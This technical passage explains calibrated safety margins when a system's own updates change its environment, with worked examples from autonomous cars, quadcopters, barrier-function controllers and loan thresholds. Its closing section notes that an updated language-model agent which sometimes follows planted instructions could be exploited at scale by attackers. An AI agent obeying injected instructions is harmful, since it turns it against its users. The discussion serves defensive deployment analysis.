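The number 2 in this example is the sensitivity, β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how much one quantity can change per unit of change in another. Let X stand for the car's next position and Y for the pedestrian's. The second subscript names the input: the car's position x, the pedestrian's position y or the car's control u. Over T time steps,

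$$A=L_{Xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{Xx}^{\,t},\qquad \beta=(L_{Yx}A+L_{Yu})\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{Yy}^{\,t}.$$

A limits how far the car's path can move per unit of change in the controls. The bracketed term limits how much that movement can affect the pedestrian in one step, and the last sum adds up these effects over the episode.

The sum grows exponentially with T if the last constant is above 1, so the bound can be very large. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation, the car's position changes by 0.1 times its velocity in each of 50 steps, so A = 5. The pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly when the car is close. If the two stay at least 0.8 units apart, the formula gives a β of about 190. Changing the planned velocity by 0.1 would then require a margin of 19 units, although the car's own path would move by at most 0.5. If the two can come arbitrarily close, no finite constant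 exists, because the pedestrian's direction of movement reverses as the car passes.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too cautious for even moderately long plans. They suggest instead running the planner at several radii and using the steepest change observed, with the probability that this estimate fails added to δ. This requires observing how pedestrians respond to plans that have not yet been certified, so it is best done in a simulator.

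### Solving for the next radius

Step 3 of the loop hides a circular calculation, since M depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the radius. One solution is to search: try a radius, compute its plan, and keep the smallest radius that is at least q + M. A faster one assumes that the plan changes by at most a fixed amount per metre of radius. Multiplying this amount by β gives the loop gain κ, the most that the prediction error can change per metre of change in the radius. For κ below 1, the smallest safe radius is

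$$r_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q\le r,\\[2mm] \dfrac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q>r.\end{cases}$$

If the current radius r in the example is 2 m and κ is 0.2, the formula gives (0.8 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1.0 m, as before. If the next calibration again gives q = 0.8 m, the radius falls to 0.83 m. If κ is 1 or more, a growing radius might never become large enough to cover the error, because each extra centimetre of radius could raise the error by a centimetre or more.

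The proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3. Under that condition, the radius's distance from its steady value shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − κ)/(2κ) per round, apart from sampling error. At κ = 0.2, the distance at least halves each round. The safety guarantee doesn't require convergence, but it does require the planner to find a plan that satisfies the new radius. It covers each update separately, not the whole sequence.

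### Cars and quadcopters in simulation

In the car simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately chose a prediction model that did not account for the pedestrian's reaction to the car. They used 1,000 paths per round, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 units, the car's plan improved, and at least 90% of pedestrians stayed within the radius. When they recalibrated each round but left out M, almost no pedestrians stayed within the radius in the early rounds, though the rate recovered once the plan stopped changing. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 and a better plan for the car, but again almost no pedestrians stayed within that radius.

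However, the pedestrian can leave the predicted region without being hit. Many of these prediction errors were harmless because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car.

The second test had one controlled quadcopter and five others that followed learned policies. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the reward for progress toward the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Every method, including those without M, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid collisions, which left little reaction to correct for.

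This test set κ to 0.6, outside the range where the proof ensures convergence. The radius converged anyway, probably because it kept shrinking, and the bound for shrinking steps alone requires only κ < 1. The calibration computes a radius for each of the five quadcopters and uses the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each quadcopter separately, but the chance that all five stay within the radius could be as low as 50%. Calibrating on the largest of the five errors in each episode would guarantee 90% coverage for all five together.

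### Controllers that respond to the current state

The car follows a plan fixed at the start of the episode. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to controllers that compute each input from the current state. These controllers rely on a learned model of how the system moves, and the calibrated margin r now has to cover the model's largest error during an episode. A new margin changes the controller, and therefore its inputs and the states the system reaches, which in turn changes the model's error.

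For safety, the controller uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. It picks an input u that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\hat f(x,u)+b\,h(x)\ \ge\ r\,\lVert\nabla h(x)\rVert ,$$

where f̂ is the learned model's prediction of the motion and b > 0 sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. The right-hand side leaves room for a model error of up to r. A control Lyapunov function does the same job for stability, with a quantity that has to keep falling as the system approaches its target.

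A correctly calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. Suppose a system is safe while x ≥ 0 and starts at a random point between 0 and 1. The learned model predicts that a positive input raises x, but it actually lowers x. The old controller always applies an input of −0.3, which raises x and keeps the system safe. Calibrating the model error on data from this controller gives a margin of about 1.34. A barrier controller with this margin and b = 0.5 applies a positive input of at least 0.84, intended to raise x. The input lowers x instead, and the system leaves the safe region within 1.2 seconds from every starting point.

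A larger margin would make things worse, because raising r by 1 raises the input by 1 and the model error by at least 2. κ is therefore at least 2, and the update rule has no solution. If the developer had included the allowance for the next update, they could not have certified this controller.

The maze test had 17 round obstacles, a target of 90% and κ = 0.3. The table gives the results after 20 rounds.

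| How the developer sets the margin | Final margin | Episodes with model error within the margin | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate and allow for the next update | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margin prevented the collisions, but allowing for the next update was not visibly safer than ordinary recalibration. A pendulum-balancing test gave a similar result. All three calibrated methods ended with a margin of about 0.53 and kept every test run stable, while only 36% of runs were stable without a margin. The allowance did preserve the statistical guarantee in these tests.

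### When the threshold changes the population

A threshold can also change who or what the system encounters. Researchers call this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it with a distribution map D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to calibration, replacing θ with the threshold λ.

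Their main example is a bank that automatically approves loan applicants whose predicted risk is at most λ and sends the rest to a person for review. Applicants respond to the threshold by making their applications look safer. The loss is 1 if the bank automatically approves someone who later falls seriously behind on payments. (In the paper, a larger λ is stricter. Here it is more permissive, as before.)

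The bank starts with the strictest threshold, at which the loss is zero. In each round it collects n examples from the population that has responded to the current threshold, λₜ. It then moves to the largest λ for which

$$\hat R_t(\lambda)+c+\tau(\lambda-\lambda_t)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The first term is the average loss that λ would have had on the current examples, c allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for the population's response to the change. Suppose α is 30%, c is 4 percentage points and τ is 1.4. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 makes the last term 7 points, so the first term can be at most 19%. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to matter.

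The sensitivity assumption limits how much the distribution of losses can change between two thresholds. Li and colleagues assume that the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most γ times the difference between the thresholds. This distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The average loss of any fixed rule then changes by at most γ times the difference between the thresholds, so the last term in the formula is large enough if τ ≥ γ. The loss must also be continuous in the threshold and must never fall as the threshold becomes more permissive.

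Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence keeps the expected loss at or below α, both right after the change and once the population has responded. The final expected loss is also at least α − Δα, where the developer chooses Δα, so the procedure doesn't stop at a threshold much stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues divide δ among the largest possible number of rounds, so the guarantee holds for all rounds together, not just for each one separately. If the sample is too small for the chosen Δα, the procedure keeps the strictest threshold.

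The experiment used public credit data with simulated responses. Each applicant could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 and did so whenever that was enough for approval. With 2,000 examples per round, α = 30% and δ = 10%, the loss stayed within the tolerance whenever τ was at least γ, which was calculated to be at most 1.38. Smaller values of τ, such as 0.5, also worked, so the calculated γ was cautious. However, the tolerance was loose. By the paper's figures, about 43% of the applicants in this balanced dataset fell seriously behind, so approving everyone would have given a loss of only 43%.

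Li and colleagues also extend the guarantee to the average of the worst 10% of losses, which suits rare, severe harms better than an overall average. The allowance must then be ten times as large, because a shift in the loss distribution could fall entirely within that worst tenth. In the test, only 6.4% of applicants fell behind, and the method needed 10,000 examples per round.

### Whether anyone can know the sensitivity

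These methods still need exchangeable data within each round, but between rounds they rely on the assumed limit on the response instead. The guarantee holds for any distribution of pedestrians or applicants, provided the environment reacts no more strongly than the developer assumes. If the pedestrian's true sensitivity were 5 instead of 2, the radius would have to be 1.3 m, and the developer could not learn this from any number of paths recorded under the old plan. The next round's data might show it, but only after the car had driven the new plan.

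For a machine with known mechanics, an engineer can often derive such a limit. This is harder for people because they make choices. Suppose that driving 0.1 m/s faster makes one pedestrian in a hundred wait instead of cross, leaving that person 5 m from where they would otherwise have been. The method for the car needs a limit that holds for every individual path, so β has to be at least 50 and the margin at least 5 m. Li and colleagues' assumption is easier to satisfy, since it concerns the distribution of losses and only 1% of pedestrians changed their behaviour. But Li and colleagues could calculate γ only because they had specified how applicants respond. A real bank would have to estimate γ from past changes to its rules.

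A strong reaction can also make the problem unsolvable. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets that have to remain valid once a model and the population's response to it have settled. If the sensitivity L in that setting is 1 or more, no method can guarantee this from a finite sample in every such environment without sometimes giving a set that includes every possible answer. For L below 1, the paper gives an algorithm whose excess error shrinks roughly like 1/((1 − L)^{3/2}√n). By this bound, L = 0.5 requires about 8 times as much data as an environment that doesn't react, and L = 0.9 about 1,000 times as much. (The 1.38 in the credit test doesn't contradict this result. It measures the change in loss per unit of threshold, and the bank can always fall back on a threshold with no loss.)

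For language-model agents, even the size of an update is hard to define. Changing one word of an email can completely change the reply. A limit on the likelihood ratio constrains the agent's actions but not how other people respond, and attackers are especially unlikely to respond in proportion to the size of the update. If the old policy never followed planted instructions and the new one follows them 1% of the time, a single success can be enough for attackers to copy the method and send it thousands of times. A developer could release the policy to a small share of users first and measure the response, but attackers may not bother with an agent until it is widely used. The measured sensitivity would then be too low, and the developer would be relying on it to expand the release.

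The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model these changes together with the ones the agent causes, and study when repeated retraining can keep up. A margin for how the world responds to a policy update doesn't cover outside drift, so a developer who expects drift has to allow for it separately, even in rounds when the policy stays the same.
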